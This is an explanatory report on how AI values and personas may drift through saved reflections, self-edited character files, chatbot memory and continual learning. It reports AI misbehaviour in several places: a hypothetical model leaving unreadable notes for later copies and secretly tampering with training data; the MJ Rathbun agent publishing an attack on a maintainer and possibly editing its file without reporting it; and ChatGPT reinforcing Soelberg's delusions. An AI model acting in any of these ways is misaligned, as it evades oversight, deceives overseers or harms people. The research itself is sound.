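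Herd's main example for the third premise is the word "people". Suppose developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and it later concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people. The wording of the value stays the same, but a pig farmer's assistant that reached this conclusion might refuse to plan any shed. Herd expects most of what an agent learns to be harmless, such as where to file a report. But the agent may store these harmless conclusions in the same way as conclusions that change how it applies its values, so he thinks it would be difficult to block only the second kind.

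The fourth premise is the least certain. A saved conclusion affects conduct only if the software retrieves it and the model acts on it, and training may have strongly disposed the model to do something else. The coding agent that reread its own bug-fixing strategies refused far fewer harmful requests, so saved text can sometimes outweigh training. However, those strategies were programming advice, and the agent had not reached any conclusion about harm.

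### Value crystallization

Herd also suggests that an agent reflecting on its values many times might notice conflicts between them and settle each one, until its values formed a coherent set. He calls this "value crystallization". It could end in reflective stability, where further reflection no longer changes the agent's values.

Suppose training has made an assistant both honest and eager to please. A farmer shows it a bad design for a shed and asks whether the design is good. The assistant says no, the farmer thanks it, and it saves the principle that honesty comes before pleasing people. Rereading that principle makes the next conflict between the two values easier to settle. But if the farmer had lost his temper, the assistant might have saved the opposite principle, and later reflections could have made it a consistent flatterer. Saving and rereading reflections could therefore improve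 or worsen a model's alignment.

In this example, the outcome depends on which conversation came first. Herd leaves open whether real agents would be this sensitive to their history, or whether developers could predict the final state from a good enough description of the initial one. He notes that earlier work on reflective stability contains little about systems with multiple or vague goals.

If values do crystallize, the timing of any attempt to shape them matters. Herd suggested in a reply to a reader that giving an agent good goals might be fairly easy before its values crystallize, but he added that it might also be close to impossible.

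Memory systems could make a settled value harder to question. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that the main methods of condensing memories discard the record of where each one came from. An assistant may keep the principle "honesty comes before pleasing people" but lose the conversation that led to it. If someone later challenges the principle, the assistant cannot check whether it came from careful reasoning, a single angry customer or a malicious message.

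### Why some conclusions might spread

Many copies of a model may share one memory. In May 2025, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued that some values would spread through such a memory because they give a model a reason to record them. For example, a model that wants to change the world over many years has a reason to tell later copies about that aim, because they can help only if they share it, whereas a model that likes short sentences has no particular reason to pass that preference on. A disposition that is rare at first could therefore become common, even if nobody intended it.

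Mallen's example is a model that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in a small, short-sighted way, such as replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a prominent note, in a form that people cannot read, encouraging later copies to improve the welfare of AI systems. After enough rounds of this, the concern might grow strong enough that the model secretly tampers with the training data of future models. Mallen allows that the original motive might be justified.

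A simple calculation, which is not in Mallen's post, shows when this kind of spread would take off. Let $w$ be the average number of notes that a copy with the disposition writes in an episode, $n$ the number of later episodes in which a copy reads each note, and $q$ the chance that a reader adopts the disposition. Each case then leads on average to

$$R = wnq$$

new ones. If $w = 0.5$, $n = 20$ and $q = 0.2$, then $R$ is 2 and the number of cases doubles with each round of notes. If only 8 later episodes read each note, $R$ is 0.8. Each spontaneous case then produces $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ cases in all, counting itself, and a disposition that arises by itself in one episode in 10,000 would appear in about one in 2,000. The disposition becomes more common in both examples, but it takes over only if $R$ is above 1.

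Good values can spread in the same way. A model that cares about honesty might leave notes urging later copies to be honest. Mallen worries that many values that lead a model to seek long-term influence are dangerous, and that tests before release could miss them. A developer can test a new model with invented memories, but cannot easily reproduce the long chain of notes that would build up over months of use.

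Mallen called the risk speculative. He proposed remedies, such as running some copies without memory, but thought research on them would be more productive later. He did not know whether such values would spread through a store of notes, shared files or further training. The quantity $q$ is also unknown for any real system. Training might make it very small, if it led most copies that read such a note to ignore or report it.

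### Simulated characters that revise their profiles

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested what models write when they can revise a description of themselves. They placed 25 characters in a simulated desert, where each had to reach water or die. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but their personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each character had two profiles listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The first was permanent, and the second began as a copy that the character could revise.

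The model rated the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. When a character's total reached a threshold, the model saw both profiles and a selection of memories, and decided whether to revise the character's profile. The researchers also saved the current profile at fixed intervals, so their records were not limited to the moments when a character had chosen to change.

In a pilot of nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The instructions did not mention self-deception, but they asked the model to compare its old and new profiles and decide whether it had changed, which may invite this sort of confession.

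A second test varied the threshold over three runs of 40 time steps.

| Threshold for reflection | Characters that revised their profile | Average time of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | step 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | step 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | step 35.0 |

More chances to reflect produced more revisions, but only 8 of the 75 trajectories included any revision to the character's profile. Many characters also died early. In the pilot, a character called Hale revised its profile five times in one run, but in six others it died before it could reflect. Those five revisions are the closest thing in the study to a chain of changes. Hale began by distinguishing what it did from how it behaved, and ended by describing itself as capable of self-deception.

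Some of the ruthless characters added rules that protected others. The ruthless group gained two such rules at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and none at 150. This may be because training had made the underlying model considerate, and its own dispositions gradually affected how it played the role. Ng and colleagues note that the desert setting or the display of both profiles could also have led to these rules. To separate these explanations, they would need an otherwise identical run without personas, which they had not done.

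The study measured only text and did not test whether the revisions predicted later conduct. A profile that forbids self-deception does not show that the model deceives itself less. The categories also relied partly on one person's judgement. The results are better evidence that models can produce fluent accounts of moral growth than that their values changed.

### After an edited description is restored

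If a model's self-description changes for the worse, its owner can restore the old version in seconds. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that this may not restore the old behaviour, because memories formed under the changed description remain and can keep its effects going. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

In the first experiment, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini began with a description instructing it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then had a series of conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which conversations to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. In each condition, the agent answered five questions about difficult decisions at work, such as what to do about a suspicious payment,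 and a second model scored the answers.

| Condition | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the original description lowered it only to 5.4. Tallam expresses this as the share of the shift that remained:

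$$H = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

By this measure, about two thirds of the change survived. As the last column shows, an owner might miss this because the restored file described a cautious agent, even though the agent's answers no longer matched that description well.

The result is limited evidence about the effect of self-description, because the users had asked for speed and confidence and the memories included those preferences. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have stored the same preferences and become just as decisive, but Tallam did not test one. The memories may therefore have carried over the users' preferences, with little contribution from the edit. The measure is also imprecise because it is based on five questions and one model's judgement.

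In a second pilot, Tallam asked GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten questions, three times each. Tallam measured each answer's distance in meaning from the control answer to the same question as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and did not use a model as judge. The ratio $H$ was the distance after the original description was restored, divided by the distance with both the edited description and the memories. It averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are not comparable with the 0.68, which measured a single trait.

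The memories this time were 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance. They were unrelated to decisiveness, and the model's behavior under the edited description could not have affected them. The remaining difference may therefore show only that adding unrelated text changes a model's answers. For instance, the short examples may have encouraged short replies. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after Tallam restored the description.

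Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot distinguish the effect of memory from the effect of changing the context in general. It had no condition that restored the original description and also removed the memories. In that condition, the model would have received the same text as in the control condition, so any difference would have shown how much its answers vary by chance. Without this comparison, the cause of the high ratios is unclear. Tallam planned a larger study that would include this condition and another that replaced the memories with neutral text of the same length.

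Neither experiment concerned morality. A cautious adviser and a decisive one may care equally about protecting a company from fraud and differ only in how long they would wait before blocking a payment. The first experiment still matters for values because it suggests that an owner should test an agent's behaviour after restoring its file, as well as reading the file.

### Coding agents that rewrite their assigned values

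In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) assigned different values to agents and then let them make revisions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and tried to improve a program for a contest problem about drawing a polygon. Each run had 15 sessions of up to half an hour. An agent started every session with the code and notes from the last one, but no memory of the conversation.

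The values came from the four broad groups of Schwartz's ten human values. The openness-to-change statement told the agent to prefer bold transformations to safe adjustments, and the conservation statement told it to reuse proven approaches. Other agents received unrelated text or a sentence saying they had no values. In one set of runs, the software restored the original statement before every session. In the other, the agent could edit the statement and keep its changes. The table gives the average final score over ten runs of each kind.

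| Assigned values | Statement fixed | Agent could revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When agents could revise their values, the gap between the best and worst of the six groups was about a third of what it was with fixed statements. Agents that started with openness did worse, and those that started with conservation did better. But the original statements still mattered. After 15 sessions, the conservation group trailed the group without values by about 16,000 points, roughly 40 per cent of its deficit of about 39,000 with fixed statements.

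This pattern is consistent with the agents returning to the dispositions their training had given them, but a simpler explanation is that they were all working on the same problem and learned similar lessons from the same scores. According to a preliminary reading by Liang and colleagues, most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task and grew to several times their original length. An agent that replaces "reuse proven approaches" with advice about drawing polygons has written down instructions for the task, and its general preferences may be the same as before. Similar scores would not show that the agents had similar values either, because a bold agent and a cautious one can solve a problem equally well.

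### The case of MJ Rathbun

Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of agents that can rewrite themselves run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer with little supervision. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw puts several text files into the context window at every turn, including SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's persona, tone and limits, and MEMORY.md, which holds preferences, important decisions and lasting facts. The agent can edit its own configuration, so if it changes SOUL.md, it will act under the new version from then on.

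*Autoreflection* (2026) notes that these agents mostly run out of public view, on personal devices and private servers, so researchers have to rely on the posts and other material the agents leave behind. One agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, left a good deal of this material. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that in February 2026 its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down, the agent published a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

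The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and released its SOUL.md. Shambaugh examined the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reprints. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI intimidate it. It also contained the line "This file is yours to evolve." If the agent had written the combative lines itself, this would be a case of drift through saved reflections.

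The operator probably wrote some of the file. Shambaugh points to spelling and grammar mistakes that are unusual for a language model, in "Your a scientific programming God!" and in a line about the "1st ammendment". The operator also had a motive to play down their part. The file included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes, so if the agent edited the file, either it didn't follow that instruction or the operator overlooked the message.

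The evidence for the agent's edits is weaker. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to revise it, and many of the lines in MJ Rathbun's version read like machine-written text, though a template could also explain that. The operator said they had given very little guidance and did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. They also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. However, the line about free speech misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", which suggests a person wrote it, so at least that part of the operator's account is doubtful. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator switched between models from several companies, so a change in the agent's manner could have come from a change of model.

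Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that it came from a person posing as an agent. He thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines of the file and the agent then made some edits and additions. The agent didn't clarify who wrote the file in a later post about it, saying, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

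A dated history of the file would have shown who added what, but the operator did not provide one. Without it, the case is poor evidence that an agent drifted by editing its own character file, though it is good evidence that a short, plain-English file of this kind can contribute to harmful conduct. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) refers to the personality drift that Shambaugh documented. To prevent such drift, the thirteen OpenClaw agents in that study were not allowed to edit SOUL.md. That is a sensible precaution, but Shambaugh treated self-editing as only one possible explanation.

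Aineko, a live agent that can edit its own character files, partly inspired Tallam's work. But Tallam made the edits in the experiments, so they do not show what such an agent would choose to write.

### Runaway change or convergence?

Saved reflections could in principle move a model further and further from its starting point. An agent that reads a saved instruction never to back down may get into arguments and conclude from them that it should be even firmer. This is a carry-over above 1 in the earlier arithmetic. By Mallen's argument, the values most likely to grow this way are those that lead a model to write them down.

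The weights, however, stay fixed and influence every revision, so they may pull the text towards what training favours, just as chains of learners move towards the assumptions they share. The ruthless characters that added protective rules and the coding agents whose scores moved closer together both fit this pattern. Each result has another plausible explanation, but neither study found groups of agents moving steadily apart. This limited evidence suggests that convergence is more likely than runaway change over short periods. The studies covered only 15 coding sessions and 40 steps in a desert, so they provide little evidence about an agent that rereads and edits its file for a year.

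Copies of a model could converge on the same view and still end up far from where they started. Suppose a thousand copies all conclude, after enough reflection, that AI systems count as people. They agree with each other, but they have moved a long way from the model that the developer tested. Their training may have led them there if it taught them to apply principles consistently without specifying what counts as a person. This kind of attractor might go unnoticed in a model that starts each conversation afresh, because no single conversation is long enough to reach it.

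Herd suggested testing such changes in text-based simulations, which existing models can take part in. Researchers could give copies of a model different character files, let them reflect and edit the files over several hundred episodes, and regularly test their decisions on unrelated tasks. Other copies would have the same files but be unable to edit them. If the copies that could edit their files grew more alike but stayed close to the others on average, their trained dispositions would be keeping them there. If they grew more alike and moved away from the others together, they would be approaching a distant attractor. If they moved steadily apart from each other, that would show that an agent's early experiences can determine its later values.

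## Persona persistence through consumer chatbot memory

Many people now use chatbots that keep notes about them between conversations. These notes can make a persona, the recognisable character a model presents, last for months even if nobody wrote a character file or tried to preserve it.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources that ChatGPT can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region. Saved memories are details that the user has asked ChatGPT to remember or that it has selected as useful. Custom instructions are the user's written directions for how ChatGPT should respond. An older version of the memory feature keeps a list of separate memories, while a newer one continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT searches past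 chats only when they seem likely to improve a reply.

ChatGPT has drawn on past chats beyond its list of saved memories since April 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from a user's history. By OpenAI's own measurements, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent.

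At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* described Claude's memory as a set of separate topics that Claude saves during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take this into account. An older version, which some business customers still had, summarised their chats every 24 hours. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their past chats. Memory is on by default for individual users and off by default for organisations on the new version. Unless the user opts in, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, so its memory leaves out much of what Claude would need to mirror the user's political views.

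Both companies let users separate one project's memory from the rest. With ChatGPT's project-only setting, chats inside and outside the project cannot refer to each other. Claude gives each project its own memory. According to an undated Anthropic help page, though, Claude also uses the user's general memory inside a project unless the user turns this off, and it can refer to the project's memory outside the project.

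Google announced in August 2025 that Gemini would refer to past chats by default, under a setting called Personal context. It also introduced temporary chats that do not affect later personalisation. Jain, Park and colleagues note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) that Gemini can also use a person's whole web search history.

Deleting the conversation where a persona first appeared may not remove the persona. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so the user has to delete both. In Claude's older system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary, but in the new one, memories remain until the user deletes them individually. Other controls stop the software from reading old memories, writing new ones, or both.

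| Control | Reads old memories | Saves new ones | Deletes old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalised | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalised | No, apart from rare safety uses | No | No |
| Claude memory, paused | No | No | No |
| Claude memory, reset | None left to read | Only if the user turns memory on again | Yes |

A user who wants to get rid of an unwelcome persona could easily choose the wrong way to do it. A personalised temporary chat, for example, still contains the old cues. OpenAI also warns that neither the memory summary nor the list of sources under a reply is complete, so the user may not be able to tell which record brought the persona back.

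### Facts, instructions and self-descriptions

A chatbot's memory can contain facts about the user, such as "keeps 400 sows", and instructions about style, such as "be blunt and skip the pleasantries". It can also contain the chatbot's descriptions of itself, such as "I am Nova, and I have chosen to stay with you".

The companies designed their memory features mainly for facts and instructions, and some users rely heavily on the instructions. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complained that the move to a summary had been disruptive because they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer". A summary can blur the precise rules that such users save.

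Anthropic's examples of what Claude remembers are about the user's work, relationships, preferences and projects, not Claude itself. But a chatbot's description of itself can enter the memory as a fact about the user. For example, "The user calls the assistant Nova and believes it is conscious" may be true of the user, and it also gives a model most of what it needs to play Nova. A search of past chats can supply more, because it may return the persona's own words.

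### How a persona comes back

Suppose a man asks a chatbot what name it would choose for itself. It answers "Nova", he writes that he is moved, and its replies become warmer. The software saves a note that he calls the assistant Nova and values their friendship. The next day he opens a new chat and types, "Hello, Nova. Do you remember me?" The software places the note in the context window, perhaps with part of the old conversation, and the model answers in the same character. This conversation produces more records, so on the third day the model has a longer shared history to refer to.

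The greeting alone might have been enough to bring back the persona, since models readily take on a character that a user addresses. Memory supplies the details that make the character seem the same as before. Researchers could separate the two influences by sending the greeting without the memory note, and the note with a neutral request.

The note's location also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that lose the developer-level text assigning their persona but keep a conversation describing it. The model can still be able to talk about the persona but no longer speak as it. Consumer products seem to avoid this problem. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that the major chatbots usually insert memories into the system-level instructions at the start of each conversation, where a persona is most stable.

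Users can also keep a persona going after a reset by supplying its context by hand. *Observations on Long-term Emotional Alignment in ChatGPT*, an unverified forum post, claims that its writer maintained an emotional companion for several months by continually doing this, and that the companion's tone adjusted to the writer's daily mood.

### Nova and the seed texts

In *Going Nova* (March 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a pattern in which chatbots, often using the name Nova, present themselves as self-aware AIs that want to keep existing. He called this an attractor state. One user's saved memories are not available to another user's chatbot, so if unconnected people kept meeting a Nova, the name and the character probably came from the model's training, combined with similar questions from users. Memory could then preserve the persona in each account. Once the name was known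 online, however, some users may have suggested it themselves.

Adele Lopez traced related personas through public Reddit posts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which she published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. Most cases she found involved OpenAI's GPT-4o and began in spring 2025. Some users shared "seeds", texts meant to bring out the same kind of persona when pasted into a new chat or another company's model. A seed is external memory that users keep themselves, so it can survive even the closure of an account.

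Lopez's evidence comes from people who chose to post, so it cannot show how common these personas are. A post in a persona's voice may have been written by the model, the user or both. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats and also released, then withdrew, an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Either change could have contributed, so the timing does not establish that memory was responsible.

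People did much of the spreading of these personas, although the word "parasitic" suggests that the personas spread themselves. In the earlier calculation of how a disposition spreads through notes, users largely determine the number of seeds and how many later conversations include them, because they decide what to post and where to paste it. Anthropic now offers an experimental way to move memories between Claude and other assistants. It is meant to carry over ordinary context, but a persona recorded in those memories could travel the same way.

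### When a companion no longer seems the same

A seed carries the text to a new model, and users of AI companions go through a similar change without choosing it when a company replaces the model behind their account. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, reports that some users found their companions unrecognisable after such updates, particularly the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. One user described the personalities of their older companions as "shaped over months of conversation". In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of 16 young adults, one participant wondered after each update whether the companion was still himself or "just another AI model that had inherited these memories".

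If those accounts kept their stored memories, the memories alone were not enough to preserve the persona, which also depended on the model's weights. But users who know about an update may look harder for differences, so their reports are only rough evidence of how much the companions changed.

Some researchers call the loss of an established character "persona collapse." *Best friends, not forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026), cited in *RealCompanion* (2026), studies it in AI companions over long periods. Personas can also fade within a single conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one that found significant drift within eight rounds. A likely reason is that the original instruction carries less weight as the conversation grows.

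Persona collapse should not automatically count as value drift. According to one study in that review, models eventually return to their default way of responding. A companion that forgets it is supposed to be a pirate has lost a role, but its underlying dispositions may not have changed. An update may change those dispositions by changing the weights, though for reasons unrelated to the user's conversations.

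### The Soelberg case

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and himself in their Connecticut home. Later that month, Julie Jargon and Sam Kessler reported in the Wall Street Journal article *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* that he had spent months discussing his paranoid beliefs with ChatGPT, which he called Bobby.

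The most direct evidence is the hours of video of the conversations that Soelberg posted online. In these excerpts, ChatGPT assured him that he was not crazy and supported his suspicions. Once, it interpreted marks on a restaurant receipt as symbols of his mother and a demon. The excerpts are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but Soelberg chose what to post, and they are not a complete log.

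The Journal also reported that Soelberg had turned on ChatGPT's memory. The memory plausibly helped Bobby and the delusions return in new chats, but the published excerpts do not show which records the software supplied for each reply. A single very long conversation could also have sustained the story, or Soelberg could have retold it each time. The Journal reported that his serious personal troubles had begun years earlier, which makes it even harder to judge what the chatbot contributed to the killing.

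In December 2025, the estate of Soelberg's mother sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. It alleged that ChatGPT was a defective product that had reinforced his delusions and directed them at his mother, and that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full chat history. With complete logs and memory records, investigators could resend Soelberg's messages to the same model without the memories and see whether it still agreed with him.

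In the excerpts, the chatbot's most harmful replies endorsed false beliefs about the world, a severe case of sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy). The name Bobby and the talk of friendship may have made the replies more persuasive, but a model could make the same errors without a persona.

### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

PersistBench contains 500 invented cases, each with 4 to 16 memories about a user and one new request. In 200 cases, the user's stored beliefs or identity should not affect the answer, and the median failure rate across 18 models was 97 per cent. Another 200 test whether memories from one part of the user's life intrude on an unrelated question, and the median failure rate was 53 per cent. In the remaining 100, the memories are relevant, so a model cannot do well on the whole benchmark by ignoring memory.

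These failure rates are far higher than an ordinary user should expect, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program that repeatedly altered the memories and questions to make three models fail. They then tested the most effective cases on three other models. The results show that nearly all current models can fail in this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both kinds of case.

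Comparing a model with memory to the same model without it is more informative. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,700 questions about 20 users. Adding memory lowered overall scores by between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent, but more than half the questions measured only whether a model repeated itself. The most relevant part is a set of 100 questions on whether a model takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas regardless of the circumstances. The table gives the results for four models, where 100 means complete resistance to automatically taking the user's side. Each range covers four memory systems.

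| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.4 | 43.4–51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 56.2–67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 49.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 55.4–60.6 |

The drops are large, but Hu and colleagues wrote the questions to invite agreement. They also built the memories from long conversations between two people and recast one speaker as the assistant, so the models may have read the records as the history of a friendship and responded as a loyal friend would. If so, the test shows something about persona as well as memory. The researchers found another possible cause in the models' attention, a measure of how strongly each part of the text influences the output. The models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length.

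Jain and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 American college students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this material, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. A memory profile distilled from the conversations raised this kind of sycophancy by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

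The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. With the conversations in context, the explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views correctly, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This looks like adaptation to a particular person, but part of the effect does not depend on who the user is. Invented conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement in personal advice, by 15 per cent in Llama 4 Scout and 9 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

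*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment from Meta, separates these influences more clearly. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to provoke unwarranted agreement, and its scoring did not penalise models for agreeing with true statements. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the message's fictional sender raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else had little effect. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Personal conversations raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user.

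The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. When a long science conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points. A consumer memory that supplies the profile at the start of each chat may therefore influence a model more than the same profile would far back in one long conversation, so frequent resets combined with memory could help a persona last.

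These experiments measure how a model responds to a fixed set of memories. None of them tests whether its sycophantic answers produce new memories that make it more sycophantic later, so although the experiments are good evidence of carry-over, they only weakly support cumulative drift.

### The part that persists in the user

Some of the continuity of a relationship with a chatbot comes from the person. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. The software erased the history after every conversation, yet people who used a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. The chatbot could not remember earlier sessions, so the change must have come from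 the participants, who may have learned how to talk to it or grown used to its replies.

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions. Users may recognise a familiar character partly because they bring their expectations with them. If so, users' reports that "she came back" after a reset are weak evidence that the model's persona persisted.

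Google DeepMind directly tested how memory affects users in *Tailored to you*, a trial published in September 2026 (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026). Over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and a third's received nothing personal.

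Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, and neither memory nor the questionnaire profile made a significant difference. Neither made people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the chatbot, report deeper self-disclosure, regret what they had shared or feel more comfortable asking chatbots for advice. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, so the null results do not mean it was too faint to detect.

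Less rigorous, exploratory analyses showed a few differences. People whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster over the five days. After the first session, when the chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, they also reported being less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this reluctance came from the chatbot's instructions to personalise its replies.

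Five days of conversation on set topics may be too short for a persona like Nova to form, and the trial measured users' attitudes rather than the model's values. Still, it is evidence against assuming that memory alone creates a strong bond, since repeated use seems to create much of that bond without memory.

### One account or every copy

Repeated role-play best explains the Nova reports. A user supplies the cues, the model plays the part, and the next conversation starts with more cues. The sycophancy experiments mostly show adaptation to one user, and some response to personal conversation in general. Neither is good evidence that the model's own values have changed, because the same weights would behave differently with another user, or with the same user and an empty memory.

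Role-play can still matter as much as values do in practice. If an assistant has taken a man's side in every family quarrel for a year, it helps him little to know that it would be fairer to a stranger. The model and his account's memory together form a system with its own consistent behavior, and that behavior could drift. To test whether it does, researchers would need to let many accounts build up memories for several months and regularly give each one the same moral dilemmas and unrelated tasks. If only a persona's name and tone had changed, its scores would stay the same.

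Persona drift stored in a user's chatbot memory affects only that user, while a change in the model's weights can affect everyone. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and one in 10,000 of them ends up with a persona that claims to be conscious. That is a thousand people, but a developer who tests the model with an empty memory may never see the claim. If an update put the same claim into the weights, all ten million users could encounter it, and a few dozen test questions would probably reveal it. Users can remove the drift from their own chatbot's memory by deleting the right records, but only the developer can correct the weights for everyone.

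Separate accounts can also drift in opposite directions. If memory makes one assistant more left-wing and another more right-wing, to match their users, the average across accounts may not change. The developer would then see a stable model even though each assistant increasingly agreed with its user. The direction of this drift depends on the user, but the cause is common, since the user's profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

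Changes to a persona in one account can spread beyond it. Users can post the persona's seed text online or move its memories to another service. Unless the user has turned the setting off, OpenAI may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models, and training on them could carry part of the change into a later version's weights.

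## Learning after deployment in the model's weights

When a developer trains a model on saved chats, the effect of those chats no longer depends on retrieval, because the model uses its weights for every reply.

### From an example to a changed model

Suppose the pig farmer's assistant plans a crowded shed, and the developer wants it to learn to suggest a roomier one. The training software shows the model the farmer's request $x$ and the better reply $y$, and calculates how probable the model finds that reply. The error signal, or loss, is

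$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A reply with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. The software then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the list of those responses, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weights now change at every step, whereas they stayed fixed in Du's equations for external memory. The altered model processes the next example, so each change builds on the last.

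A developer who finds a bad note can delete it, but *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The same weights produce advice about sheds, tax and medicine, so an update meant for one subject can alter advice on the others.

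### What is in use in late 2026

S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most generative AI systems in use do not update their weights while they run. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning (repeated updates from new experience after the original training) would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In November, the start-up Noeri still described current models as frozen after training, though it had an incentive to do so because it was announcing an alternative.

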